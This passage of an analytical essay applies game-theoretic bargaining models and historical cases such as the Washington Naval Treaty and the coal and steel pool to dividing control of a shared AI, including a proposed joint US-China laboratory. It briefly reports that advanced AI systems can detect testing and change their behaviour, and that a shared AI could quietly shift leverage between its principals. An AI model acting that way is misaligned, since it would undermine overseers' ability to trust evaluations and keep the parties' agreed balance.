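One of Chadefaux's main examples of a trade in capabilities is the Washington Naval Treaty. After the First World War, Britain still had the largest navy, but the United States had a larger economy and planned a fleet "second to none", and Japan was building quickly. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships (the largest warships) and a limit on the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese capital ships in the ratio 10:10:6. The treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

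This resembles the model in that the United States was the rising party and gave up ships it was already building. Britain accepted equality because it expected to come third in an unlimited race.

Japan's part of the deal shows how precisely states can calculate such trades. Its navy thought it needed at least 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and the American navy broadly agreed, which is why the United States insisted on 60%. In return for accepting this ratio, the chief Japanese delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, obtained a ban on further fortification of Pacific islands held by the three powers, which stopped the United States from building stronger bases near Japan. In *The Washington Naval Treaty*, Somogyi and Blanton (2022) view the exchange less favourably and say Japan resented the ban, along with other restrictions on its expansion.

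The treaty also shows how hard it is to cover every source of strength. It did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and it allowed each signatory to convert two capital ships into aircraft carriers. Navies put more effort into these ships, and carriers later played a leading part in the Pacific War. The signatories failed to agree on limits for smaller warships in 1927 and set them only in 1930. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would not renew the London treaty, and the system soon collapsed.

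The case proves that rivals can bargain over capabilities and carry out the bargain by physically destroying them, but not that they avoided a war by doing so. Chadefaux quotes contemporaries who took the risk of an Anglo-American war seriously, but according to Somogyi and Blanton, money was the most important motive. Voters wanted lower military spending, and a government that wanted only to save money would have signed much the same treaty.

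### Pooling coal and steel

In the second case, the parties pooled a capability instead of reducing it. In 1951, six countries created the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed French and West German coal and steel under a common High Authority. The aim, in the words of the European Union's *Schuman declaration May 1950*, was to make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

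France had first tried to keep Germany weak. *European Integration as a Solution to War* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier, 2005) describes a 1946 French plan for the Allies to cap German steel output and send France an extra 20 million tons of German coal a year. The plan failed in 1947, when the Americans insisted that German output rise. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, then proposed pooling coal and steel production. He told the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that any rearmament would show up first in the production of coal, iron and steel, so joint control would calm French fears. Adenauer welcomed the chance to show that Germany wanted peace, and Schuman's plan also promised to end Allied limits on German industry.

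Chadefaux argues that the European Coal and Steel Community improved on the Versailles treaty because it let Germany keep growing. Its High Authority could fine firms that broke the rules but had no physical means of enforcement. It could still give early warning, because the rules were precise enough that a lasting violation would look deliberate and reveal hostile intentions. Parties sharing an AI could use a similar arrangement if both staffed the data centre and could see each other's use of chips, though nobody has shown that this would work as well for software as for steel.

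Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier go further and argue that such institutions can replace preventive war. They point to fixed voting weights, penalties for leaving and transfers of strategic resources, which make it harder for a growing member to use its strength against the others. The diaries and private letters they cite are good evidence that French leaders wanted security against Germany and did not merely use peace to sell an economic plan.

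It is much less clear whether the pool restrained Germany. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, call it "mainly a paper tiger". France kept controlling domestic steel prices in violation of the treaty, and efforts to break up Germany's concentrated industry had ended by 1958. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most firms ignored its pricing rules, and France, Germany and Italy refused to let it take charge during the coal crisis of 1959. These failures concern prices, subsidies and cartels, so the pool might still have exposed a secret arms programme, but they make it hard to believe that the pool could have stopped one.

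Peace may also have had other causes. In *Europe United*, Rosato (2010) argues that France and West Germany built the Community to balance against the Soviet Union and each other. American troops and guarantees also protected both countries. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier reply that integration continued after the Soviet threat disappeared, and that few people in the early 1950s foresaw how long the American guarantee would last. Still, the United States had already blocked France's attempt to weaken Germany through policy, so France probably could not have chosen a preventive war in 1950.

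### Restraint that nobody sees

Chadefaux believes that known negotiations understate how often states limit their own power, because a state that expects a build-up to alarm its rivals may never start one. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack, and no treaty recorded this decision. Chadefaux uses the same reasoning to answer the objection that pre-emptive wars are extremely rare, arguing that they may be rare because states remove the danger early.

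He is probably right that restraint often leaves no trace, but this makes his theory hard to refute. A visible agreement supports it, and so does the absence of both agreements and wars. Choiseul's policy is better evidence than a quiet border, because historians can identify the fleet he chose not to build and why. A convincing test would need many such cases, including some in which a government considered restraint and rejected it.

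Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, give a formal reason to expect restraint. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make, not from economic growth outside their control. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war is enough to keep the peace, because a state gains nothing from a build-up that it knows would trigger an attack.

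The danger returns when a state can build in secret and reveal the result only when it is too late to stop. Its rival may then attack without conclusive evidence. Suppose party 2 would lose 0.1 by breaking off early and 0.4 if party 1 secretly completed a build-up. Party 2 does better to break off as soon as it thinks the chance of a build-up is above one in four. It may therefore wreck the shared project even though party 1 has built nothing. Party 1 can't solve this simply by denying a build-up, since it would also deny one if it were building.

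In this model, preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about what the other side is doing. Powell's result doesn't require it, because in his model leverage shifts whether or not party 1 chooses it. For a shared AI, new chip plants and power stations would be easy to see, while a copied model or a secret training run might not be. Inspection would help most with detecting copied models and secret training runs.

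A threat of preventive war can also prevent an agreement if it becomes credible only later. Spaniel (2015), in *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, studied states that might suspend a weapons programme in return for compensation. Such a state can reach a deal with its rival if preventive war is never an option. But if the rival cannot credibly threaten war now and will be able to later, the state has to build while it can, because afterwards it would have no leverage to obtain compensation.

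Uncertainty about how strong a rival will become can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* examines states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often than in models where everyone foresees the shift. Uncertainty about whether a rival is secretly arming can still lead to war.

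## What laboratory experiments on shifting power have found

The models assume that both parties can work out every later round and that neither cares about fairness. Experimenters have tested the models' predictions by having students play the games for small sums of money. In a laboratory, they can set the odds, the costs and the chance of further rounds exactly.

### When bargaining is more likely to continue

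In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had students play Fearon's preventive-war game with a resource worth 1 in each round. Party 1's chance of winning a fight rose from 0.3 in the first round to 0.7 from the second round on, and fighting reduced each player's payoff by 0.2.

After each round, the computer randomly continues or ends the game, and the probability of continuing serves as the discount factor. Tingley set this probability at 0.3 for 36 students and at 0.7 for another 36. Each student played 11 opponents in turn, then played them all again.

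When the chance of another round is 0.7, fighting in the first round is worth 2.13 to party 2. Accepting even the whole resource in that round would be worth only 1.56, so party 2 should reject every offer. When the chance is 0.3, the game will probably end before party 1 can use its new strength. Fighting is then worth only 0.80 to party 2, which should accept any offer of about 0.73 or more. Party 1 should offer that amount, and neither party should fight.

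| First-round offers that party 2 rejected | Chance of continuing 0.3 (theory: settle) | Chance of continuing 0.7 (theory: fight) |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first pass | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second pass | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first pass | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second pass | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers, the two groups differed slightly, and only after practice (p = 0.08, one-sided test). The difference was much clearer among generous offers, but even then experienced players accepted about two in five when the theory predicts fighting and rejected about a third when it predicts a settlement.

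Some of the fighting in the short game happened because party 1 offered too little. Its offers averaged 0.56 in the first pass and 0.63 in the second, so party 2 was often right to refuse. Even an offer of exactly 0.7 is slightly too low. Tingley attributes much of the gap to inexperience, since offers moved towards 0.73 with practice and the difference between the two groups grew. He also ran the long game with students on a game theory course. Students who had already heard a lecture on repeated games were about 9% more likely to reject the first offer, but the margin of error runs from 5% less likely to 25% more likely, so this adds little evidence.

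The direction of the main result still matters because it is the opposite of the usual pattern in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, and a longer future usually helps people cooperate. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, also found more fighting when the future mattered more, using a game in which players' later positions depend on whether they fought or settled.

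### Switching the commitment problem off

Tingley's long and short games differ in the commitment problem and also in how much players can win. The long game has more to win, so the fixed cost of fighting is only 6% of the expected total, compared with 14% in the short game. The theory predicts a settlement in the short game even if fighting is free, but real players may still respond to the cost.

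Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, avoided this difficulty by keeping the shift in power and varying whether there was a commitment problem. The theory predicts fighting only when there is one, and conflict did rise sharply in that case. Quek also varied whether the players had private information, and found no significant difference in how often they fought. This gives some support to Powell's decision to set private information aside, but the support is limited because Quek made the comparison while power was shifting, when players already had another reason to fight.

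### A shift slightly too large to cover

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) used a shorter game with 470 students in Nanjing. It has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. Party 1 makes both offers, and only party 2 can start a fight. A fight at either stage cancels all earlier divisions. The winner takes all 20 tokens, and each player pays 5.

In the baseline, party 2's chance of winning a fight falls from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second. Fighting in the first stage is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to party 2. Party 1 can hand over at most 10 tokens in that stage, and has no reason to give anything more in the second, when fighting would be worth only 1 token to party 2. Party 2 should therefore fight in the first stage, no matter what party 1 offers.

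In a second version, party 2's chance starts at 70%, so fighting is worth 9 and an offer of 9 or 10 should prevent it. A third version keeps the baseline odds but makes party 1's plan for the second stage binding, which should also prevent fighting. The remaining versions let the players chat for two minutes before each game, keep the same pairs together for all 20 games, or change the cost of fighting to 9 tokens or 1.

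| Version | Students | Value of fighting at once to party 2 | Theory | Party 2 fought in stage 1 | Party 2 fought when offered all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 11 | Fight | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller shift | 80 | 9 | Settle | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Binding plan | 70 | 11 | Settle | 44.3% | – |
| Chat | 80 | 11 | Fight | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner | 80 | 11 | Fight | 37.4% | 32.5% |
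| High cost | 40 | 7 | Settle | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Low cost | 40 | 15 | Fight | 71.8% | 65.2% |

A larger shift in power, a non-binding plan and a lower cost of fighting all led to more conflict, as the theory predicts. But the rates of conflict were not close to the 0% or 100% that the theory also predicts. Players who could chat fought less often than players facing the smaller shift, even though the theory predicts that the first group would always fight and the second never would.

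With the smaller shift, party 1 offered less than 9 about half the time. Party 2 should have rejected all of those offers but rejected only 54%. It also rejected a quarter of the offers of 10, which were worth more to it than fighting.

Binding plans failed to raise party 1's earnings for a similar reason. Party 1 needed to promise at least 11 tokens over the two stages, but promised less in 42% of cases. Party 2 fought 60% of the time after those offers and 32% of the time after adequate ones. In theory, the power to commit should raise party 1's average payoff from −1 to 9. Party 1 earned 3.6, compared with 3.7 in the baseline, partly because it sometimes promised more than it needed to. Party 2's earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8.

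### Why players settled when they should have fought

Abbink and colleagues suggest two reasons why party 2 so often accepted 10 tokens in the baseline. Players who dislike risk may prefer a certain 10 tokens to a fight, which is worth 11 on average but has an 80% chance of gaining 15 and a 20% chance of losing 5. Players may also consider the offer fair, since 10 tokens now and none later is an equal split of the 20.

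Fairness can't fully explain party 2's choices. When fighting cost 1 token, party 2 rejected the same equal split 65% of the time, and rejected smaller offers about as often. When fighting cost 9, an offer of 7 should have been enough, but party 2 tended to insist on 10. The experimenters think it was willing to fight at a loss to teach party 1 to offer more. If so, it succeeded, since party 1 came to offer 10 almost every time and fighting nearly stopped in later games.

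This fits poorly with Fearon's game, in which party 2 cannot keep half by threatening to fight for it. The students seem to have made that sort of threat believable. But little money was at stake. Five tokens were worth one yuan, so in the baseline a party 2 that accepted 10 tokens instead of fighting gave up an average of about three US cents. People may be more willing to act on a sense of fairness, or more likely to make mistakes, when the amounts are that small.

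Free conversation cut first-stage fighting by about half, which the theory does not explain. In every version without binding plans, party 1 also had to announce what it meant to offer in the second stage, but these announcements made no detectable difference. Pairs who could chat seem to have settled on one of two equal splits, either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. The second split requires party 2 to trust party 1 after the odds have shifted. Party 2 rejected first-stage offers of 5 only 31% of the time when the players could chat, compared with 66% in the baseline.

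Keeping the same partner also reduced fighting. This looks like the opposite of Tingley's result, but in Tingley's game party 2 never recovers the strength it loses. The students in Nanjing began each new game with the original odds, so party 2 regained its strength and could reward or punish what party 1 had done. Neither experiment was about AI, but bargaining over a shared AI would be closer to Tingley's game if leverage gained at one retraining lasted into the next.

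### Experiments in which the parties' choices affect the odds

The experimenters fixed the later odds in advance in both Tingley's game and the Nanjing game, so party 1 grew just as strong after a generous first offer as after a mean one. The experiments therefore test Powell's condition, which concerns shifts too large for any promise to offset, more directly than Fearon's claim about concessions that change later bargaining power. Tingley's long game meets Powell's condition, and so does the low-cost version of the Nanjing game if we assume that party 1 could also fight. Under that assumption, the Nanjing baseline lies exactly on the boundary of the condition, so the prediction of war there depends on party 1 making the offers.

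No published experiment seems to let the agreed division itself determine later bargaining power, whether the negotiators are people or language models. In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) knew of only three earlier experiments on power that shifts over time, but their list omits Quek's.

In March 2026, Lu Dong and Lingbo Huang, two of the Nanjing experimenters, registered the closest design so far. Their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) describes a two-stage game in which closer economic ties give the parties more to divide but also shift the odds further towards party 1. With medium ties, party 2 expects 15 points from fighting at once and party 1 can offer only 13, so they should fight. With close ties, party 2 still expects 15 points from fighting, but party 1 can offer 20. Party 2 can also spend 2 points on a sanction that would raise its later chance of winning from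 30% to 70%.

In one version of the experiment registered as *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, party 2 chooses how close the ties will be, and so how much leverage it stands to lose. But it chooses before the bargaining starts, and the division still has no effect on the odds. The plan is inconsistent about who gains from the sanction. One hypothesis is that party 1 earns more when party 2 can use it, but in the table of predicted payoffs party 1 earns 3 points less. The registry entry lists a planned sample of 360 participants and no results.

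Jiang and colleagues studied a gradual shift instead of a sudden one. In their experiment, 296 students played in fixed pairs for 21 periods, during which one player's strength rose from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other's fell from 0.8 to 0.2. In each period they split a sum equally unless someone challenged, in which case a tenth of it was lost and they divided the rest according to strength. If players had cared only about money, someone would have challenged in 76% of periods. Someone did so in 74% of periods when the sum shrank over time, 68% when it stayed constant and 58% when it grew. The experimenters explain the restraint by a psychological cost of challenging and by the stronger player's hope that the other will also hold back later. The game does not test the commitment problem, because players make no offers and a challenge does not stop the shift.

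*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a repeated game between language models in which agents gain from mutual restraint but each has a reason to strike first. War often broke out early. Adding players raised the probability of war by 16 percentage points, and a known final period also raised it. In the basic version, some agents argued for striking first as a precaution, while others tried to maintain cooperation. The game includes the fear of being attacked, which the Nanjing experimenters deliberately excluded by letting only party 2 fight, but it has no divisible object whose shares change the odds of winning a fight.

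An experiment on Fearon's own game could test two opposing predictions. Abbink and colleagues expect that making the odds depend on the division, rather than fixing them in advance, would lead to more preventive wars, because a greedy first offer would then also threaten party 2's future strength. Fearon's model predicts no fighting if the odds change smoothly.

The refusals in Nanjing give some reason to doubt that people would follow Fearon's path to the end. Even when fighting was very costly and party 1 offered more than enough, party 2 fought 7.8% of the time. If players refused adequate offers at that rate in every round, only about 44% of pairs would complete ten rounds of concessions without a breakdown, and about 6% would complete 35. The rate might fall with practice, as it did in Nanjing, but parties to a real dispute may not have that opportunity.

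## What the models say about dividing an AI's objectives

No published model seems to cover the case where the weights in a shared AI's objectives change the parties' later bargaining power. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) comes close. In it, two players, who could be individuals, companies or states, build a machine to act for both and bargain over numerical weights on their interests. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) continues this work but leaves to future research the case where the parties keep some control over the system after building it, which is the only case where a weight agreed today could affect the next negotiation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies international relations theory to states competing over powerful AI, but it does not divide one AI's objectives between them.

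Applying the models of Fearon, Powell and Chadefaux to a shared AI therefore goes beyond the published work, and some parts of the models carry over more easily than others.

| Part of the model | For territory | For a shared AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Land held | Weight in the objectives, or a fraction of the AI's service | Good for service, worse for weights |
| Leverage function | How land turns into military odds | How service turns into the ability to seize, replace or do without the system | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |
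| Breakdown | A war that the winner survives alone | Exit, sabotage, seizure or a rival project | Poor if both parties can leave with a copy |
| Round | Time needed to turn land into strength | Time from one retraining to the next | Good only if party 2 can see a change before it takes effect |
| Patience | Concern for later rounds | The same, adjusted for growth and for the chance that the project ends | Fair |

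### Weights and what they deliver

In Fearon's game, a state's share of the land also determines its benefits, but a party's weight in an AI's objectives may not work this way. Suppose the AI has a fixed number of computing hours to spend and maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' gains. If every extra hour helps a party as much as the last one did, the AI spends all its hours on the party with the larger weight, even if the weights are 0.51 and 0.49.

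Diminishing returns make this less extreme. If each doubling of a party's hours adds the same benefit, a weight of 0.6 gets 60% of the hours. If a party needs four times the hours to double its benefit, a weight of 0.6 gets 69%. Both cases are compatible with Fearon's argument, because the parties can bargain over hours and then set the weights that produce the split they want. Without diminishing returns, no weight produces a 55:45 split, so Party 2 can't make a small concession and the AI becomes indivisible. The parties could avoid this by writing their agreement in terms of hours, or another measurable service, instead of weights in a sum.

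### How much leverage comes from the AI

The slope of the leverage function depends on how much of a party's strength comes from the shared AI. Two nuclear powers would still have their arsenals if the project broke up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report a worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. They add that Fearon doubts this, because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even an AI far more intelligent than people. If he is right, the leverage function between nuclear powers is fairly flat, at least for war. Two companies sharing an AI have no such deterrent, so theirs could be much steeper.

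A party also has leverage if it holds resources the project needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that America's allies have this leverage. They would prefer to join a project led by the United States, but if excluded, they could put their resources into a joint project of their own. That project might be competitive, and losing the allies' resources would in any case slow the American project relative to China's.

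### Breakdown when both parties can keep a copy

The models fit a shared AI worst when bargaining breaks down. In Fearon's game, the winner of a war gets all the land and the loser has nothing left, whereas two parties that leave a shared AI project could each take a full copy of the model.

A copy would keep a party's odds from falling very far, however small its share became, so the leverage function would be flatter. For example, the straight line with b = 0.6 gives a party with almost no share a one-in-five chance of prevailing. But the copy loses value as newer models appear, so it protects a party only while the old model remains useful.

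Copying also makes a breakdown in bargaining less damaging. This shrinks the slices that party 1 can take in Fearon's game, but it makes sudden shifts in bargaining power more dangerous.

Chips can't be copied, so if both parties have the model, they mainly have to divide the computing power to run it, which is much more like land than the model is.

If bargaining broke down, the United States and China would probably race each other with separate projects. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. How much a race would destroy is an important and disputed question.

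### Changes that party 2 cannot see in time

In Fearon's game, party 2 can always respond to a new demand before that demand shifts the odds. If party 1's gains strengthened it at once, party 1 could take everything in a single demand, because party 2 would already have no chance of prevailing and would only lose another 0.5 by breaking off. If party 2 held a copy of the AI that gave it a one-in-five chance of prevailing, breaking off would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5, and party 1 could no longer take everything.

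A hidden change in the AI's objectives would have much the same effect as an instant one, because party 2 would learn of it only after party 1 had grown stronger. Such changes are much harder to see than a moved border. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. They add that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. A party that inferred its weight in the AI's objectives from how the AI behaved in tests could be badly mistaken.

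Suppose the tests can detect a shift of 0.02 but nothing smaller. With b = 1, δ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, party 2 would knowingly give up only 0.005 in one round, so party 1 could secretly take almost four times as much. Comparing each new version with the original agreement, not just the previous version, would at least stop these shifts from adding up unnoticed. Computing hours are easier to measure than weights, which is another reason to write the agreement in hours.

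### Patience when the benefits grow

The land in Fearon's game yields the same benefit in every round, but an AI's benefits may grow quickly. If they grow by 10% a round, and the damage from a breakdown grows with them, parties with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 will bargain as if it were 0.99. Each slice is then a smaller part of the whole, but small jumps in leverage are more dangerous.

The chance that the project ends for outside reasons has the opposite effect. A 10% chance in each round that a new technology makes the shared AI worthless lowers a δ of 0.99 to about 0.89. Leaders could therefore care a great deal about the future and still bargain impatiently. Two parties could also differ in effective patience because one expects the project to last longer, and Chadefaux showed that unequal patience can cause breakdown.

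### Weight on ends and help with instruments

So far, a larger share has meant more service from the AI, but the kind of service matters at least as much. Chadefaux's distinction between benefits and capabilities applies here too. An AI can provide benefits that a party wants for their own sake, such as its citizens' health or clean rivers, or capabilities such as computing power, intelligence about rivals, weapons and money.

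If a party's share of the AI did not affect its leverage, b would be 0 and the division would stop changing after party 1's first demand. Repeated concessions are a danger only because part of the AI's service adds to a party's leverage.

Fearon's leverage function does not show how large this part is. He notes that the function either leaves out each side's choice between consumption and arms or assumes that both sides have already made it optimally. Chadefaux calls how far benefits turn into capabilities "an empirical matter", and nobody seems to have measured it for an AI.

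There is reason to expect a large overlap between AI's military and civilian uses. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the same frontier models will serve both, and that the civilian uses will be even more important. A state can stop building missiles and spend the money on hospitals, but if it gives up advanced AI, it also gives up the medicine and economic growth that AI would bring. They conclude that AI disarmament is a "nonstarter".

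Others think developers can at least favour some capabilities. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that an international project should selectively speed up helpful capabilities. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a similar test for sharing safety research with a rival. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. But it warns that learning how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to learning how to build it.

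These positions are compatible, because even if one model can do both kinds of work, the people running it can still record how many hours it spends on each. The record would be least reliable in fields such as biology and computer security, where the same research can be used for attack as well as for health or defence.

### How weight on ends can still raise leverage

Even if the agreement gives weight only to each party's final goals, and nobody asks the AI for weapons, the AI may still strengthen the party it favours. A stronger party is better able to get what it wants. Rendall and colleagues describe a common argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources. They discuss an AI that pursues its own goals, but the argument also applies to one that pursues a party's goals.

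Suppose the AI gives party 1's gains a weight of 0.6 and party 2's a weight of 0.4, and can move leverage from party 2 to party 1. Suppose also that it values leverage as a means to later benefits, and that an extra unit is worth the same to both parties. The AI would then make the transfer even if nearly a third of the leverage were lost on the way. With a weight of 0.7 on party 1's gains, it would do so even if more than half were lost. At equal weights, it would have no reason to move any. An AI with unequal weights could therefore widen the gap between the parties before they renegotiate.

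The AI can also increase a party's bargaining power by saving it money. If the AI makes party 1's hospitals cheaper to run, party 1 can spend the savings on chips. A ban on military work would not prevent this, since the AI has done only medical work.

The parties could respond by dividing the ends however they liked and sharing the instruments equally. If the AI discovered a better chip design while working for party 1, party 2 would get the design too. This is easier with an AI than it was with navies, because party 1 can give party 2 a copy of the design and keep its own. Party 1 also can't take the design back later, so party 2 doesn't have to rely on a promise. But if only party 1 has factories that can make the chip, equal access to the design won't give the parties equal leverage, and party 1 may need to supply more than the design.

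### A tipping point at one third

An invented example shows how the split between ends and instruments could decide who ends up with the AI. Its numbers come from no published source. Suppose sensitivity is three times the fraction of the AI's service that goes into capability:

b = 3 × (fraction of service that goes into capability)

If the AI only built capability, b would be 3, and an increase in party 1's share from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise its odds from 0.5 to 0.8. If a fifth of the service went into capability, the same gain in share would raise its odds only to 0.56. As before, party 1 makes the offers, δ is 0.9 and each party loses 0.5 in a breakdown. The resting points come from Fearon's formula for stable divisions.

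| Fraction going into capability | b | Resting point | From an equal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.57, stable | Party 1 settles at 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.625, stable | Party 1 settles at 0.625 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70, stable | Party 1 settles at 0.70 |
| 1/3 | 1 | None | Party 1 takes everything |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.25, unstable | Party 1 takes everything |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.40, unstable | Party 1 takes everything |

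When the fraction is 0.2, party 1's share approaches 0.625 whether it starts above or below that value. From an equal split, it reaches about 0.56 after ten rounds and 0.62 after fifty. When the fraction is 0.5, party 1's share moves away from 0.4. From an equal split, it is only 0.54 after ten rounds, but party 1 holds everything by round 45. If party 1 had started with 0.35, party 2 would have ended up with nearly everything.

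The tipping fraction is one third, where b equals 1. Between 0.30 and about 0.37, party 1 takes everything whatever the starting division, but only because it makes the offers. With these numbers, parties that wanted to be safe would have to keep the fraction well below 0.30.

The tipping fraction depends on the multiplier of 3, which is a guess. It would be one sixth if the multiplier were 6. With a multiplier below 0.9, the division would settle even if the AI only built capability.

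The multiplier would probably rise as AI came to provide more of each party's strength. An agreement that limits capability work to a fifth of the service is safe when the multiplier is 3, since b is 0.6. If the multiplier doubled under the same agreement, b would rise to 1.2, and a division that had settled at 0.625 would start moving again until party 1 had everything. The parties would therefore need to review the limit as the AI improved and before they reached the tipping point, while each still had enough leverage to insist on a lower limit.

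The example also assumes that the parties value capability work as much as any other service. If it had no value outside a breakdown, an AI that devoted a fifth of its effort to it would provide benefits of only 0.8 a round. A breakdown would reduce the parties' total benefits from 10 to 9, an average of 0.9 a round, if the winner no longer needed to devote anything to leverage. Breakdown would then waste less than peace, and Fearon's peaceful result would no longer hold, because it depends on breakdown being wasteful. This is a separate reason to limit capability work, even when the division is stable.

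### A joint laboratory for the United States and China

Goldstein and Salib have made the most specific proposal this reasoning applies to, although they do not use these models. They want the two governments to jointly create the world's best AI laboratory by merging a leading company from each country. As an example, they suggest merging OpenAI and DeepSeek into "OpenSeek". The laboratory would train one base model and tune it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The governments would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

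They argue that both countries would do better to get transformative AI at the same time than to race for it. A country that fell behind in a race might attack while it still could. A simple promise to share models would not prevent a race, because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one. If the two countries jointly own the best laboratory, each can be confident that it is using the most advanced AI.

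Each country gets its own version of the AI, so neither version has to weigh one country's interests against the other's. The governments therefore don't have to divide an AI's objectives, and the main thing left to divide is computing power.

| Term | What it helps to equalise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One base model for both | The quality of the model each could take away | Who controls the training of the next one |
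| Merged staff | Technical knowledge | What staff learn or build elsewhere |
| Two tuned versions | Each country's ability to pursue its own ends | How much work each version does on weapons or intelligence |
| Roughly equal computing power for running models | How many copies each can run | Where the chips are, who makes them, and who can cut them off |
| Both governments' AI investment goes to the laboratory | Spending on rival projects | Secret projects |

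Goldstein and Salib recognise that the equal split of computing power does most to equalise leverage, since the best model is of little use to a country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival. But they do not say how unequal a "roughly" equal split could be. If half of each version's work went into capability, as in the last row of the earlier table, neither country would be dissatisfied with any share between 0.4 and 0.6 at a δ of 0.9. At a δ of 0.99, with the same cost of breakdown, the range would be only 0.49 to 0.51. If a fifth of the work went into capability, mistakes in the split would matter less, because the division would tend to move back towards the middle.

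The proposal does not limit capability work. Each government could use its whole half for military research, and each would have reason to do so if it thought the other might. If both did, their odds would stay equal, but any later difference in computing power would have a much larger effect.

Equal computing power also does not guarantee equal leverage. Suppose party 1 hosts most of the chips, which gives it a 60% chance of prevailing when the shares are equal. If a fifth of the service goes into capability, the stable division moves from 0.625 to 0.875. The ten-point advantage shifts the division by 25 points because each concession party 1 wins gives it more leverage. If half the service goes into capability, party 1 is dissatisfied even with an equal split, and it ends up with everything or nearly everything on every peaceful one-way path, whoever makes the offers. A joint laboratory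 would therefore need to divide physical control of the chips and electricity as carefully as the right to use them.

### Getting to an equal split

Goldstein and Salib expect the laboratory to preserve the present balance of power. It may preserve the military balance, but equal computing power would change the balance in AI. The Carnegie Endowment says Chinese researchers have far less computing power than American ones because of US export controls. An equal split would require a large, early concession from the United States.

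Suppose, for illustration, that the agreement raised China's odds in a breakdown from 0.3 to 0.5. By Powell's condition, very patient parties could not avoid a breakdown that would destroy less than about 17% of the value. Goldstein and Salib think a race could end in war or in people losing control of AI, so they would presumably put the loss much higher. A government that thought it could win a race with little loss would refuse the agreement. The proposal therefore depends on both governments believing that a race would cause very large losses.

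American policy is mixed on this. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's aim of "global AI dominance", but note that the administration has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions.

Secret projects are a harder problem than suggested by Goldstein and Salib, who rely on the joint laboratory staying ahead of everyone else. Each government would have the laboratory's latest model and know its methods, so a secret project could start from the same point and would need only a modest improvement to get ahead. More computing power would help the laboratory keep its lead, but that advantage may not last, since Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

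### Criticism of similar proposals

There seems to be no published critique of Goldstein and Salib's proposal, and so no reply from them, but critics of similar ideas raise objections that would apply to it.

The most common concern is verification. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics think China has often been deceptive in arms control and would use talks mainly to complain about export controls. It adds that the only round of AI talks in Geneva, in 2024, made no meaningful progress, and that diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. But it also says China has since paid more attention to AI risks. The joint laboratory would make some verification easier, since both countries' staff would work on the same systems, but it would not show what either government was doing elsewhere.

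Rendall and colleagues discuss plans to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly, modelled on the 1946 American proposals for controlling atomic energy. They think such plans face some of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy. They have more hope for joint safety research, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent AI. In the models' terms, safety research is attractive because it benefits both sides while changing their relative leverage very little.

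*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do, and that their joint work includes AI safety. This makes a merged staff easier to imagine, but it is much weaker evidence that the two governments would share control of the chips.

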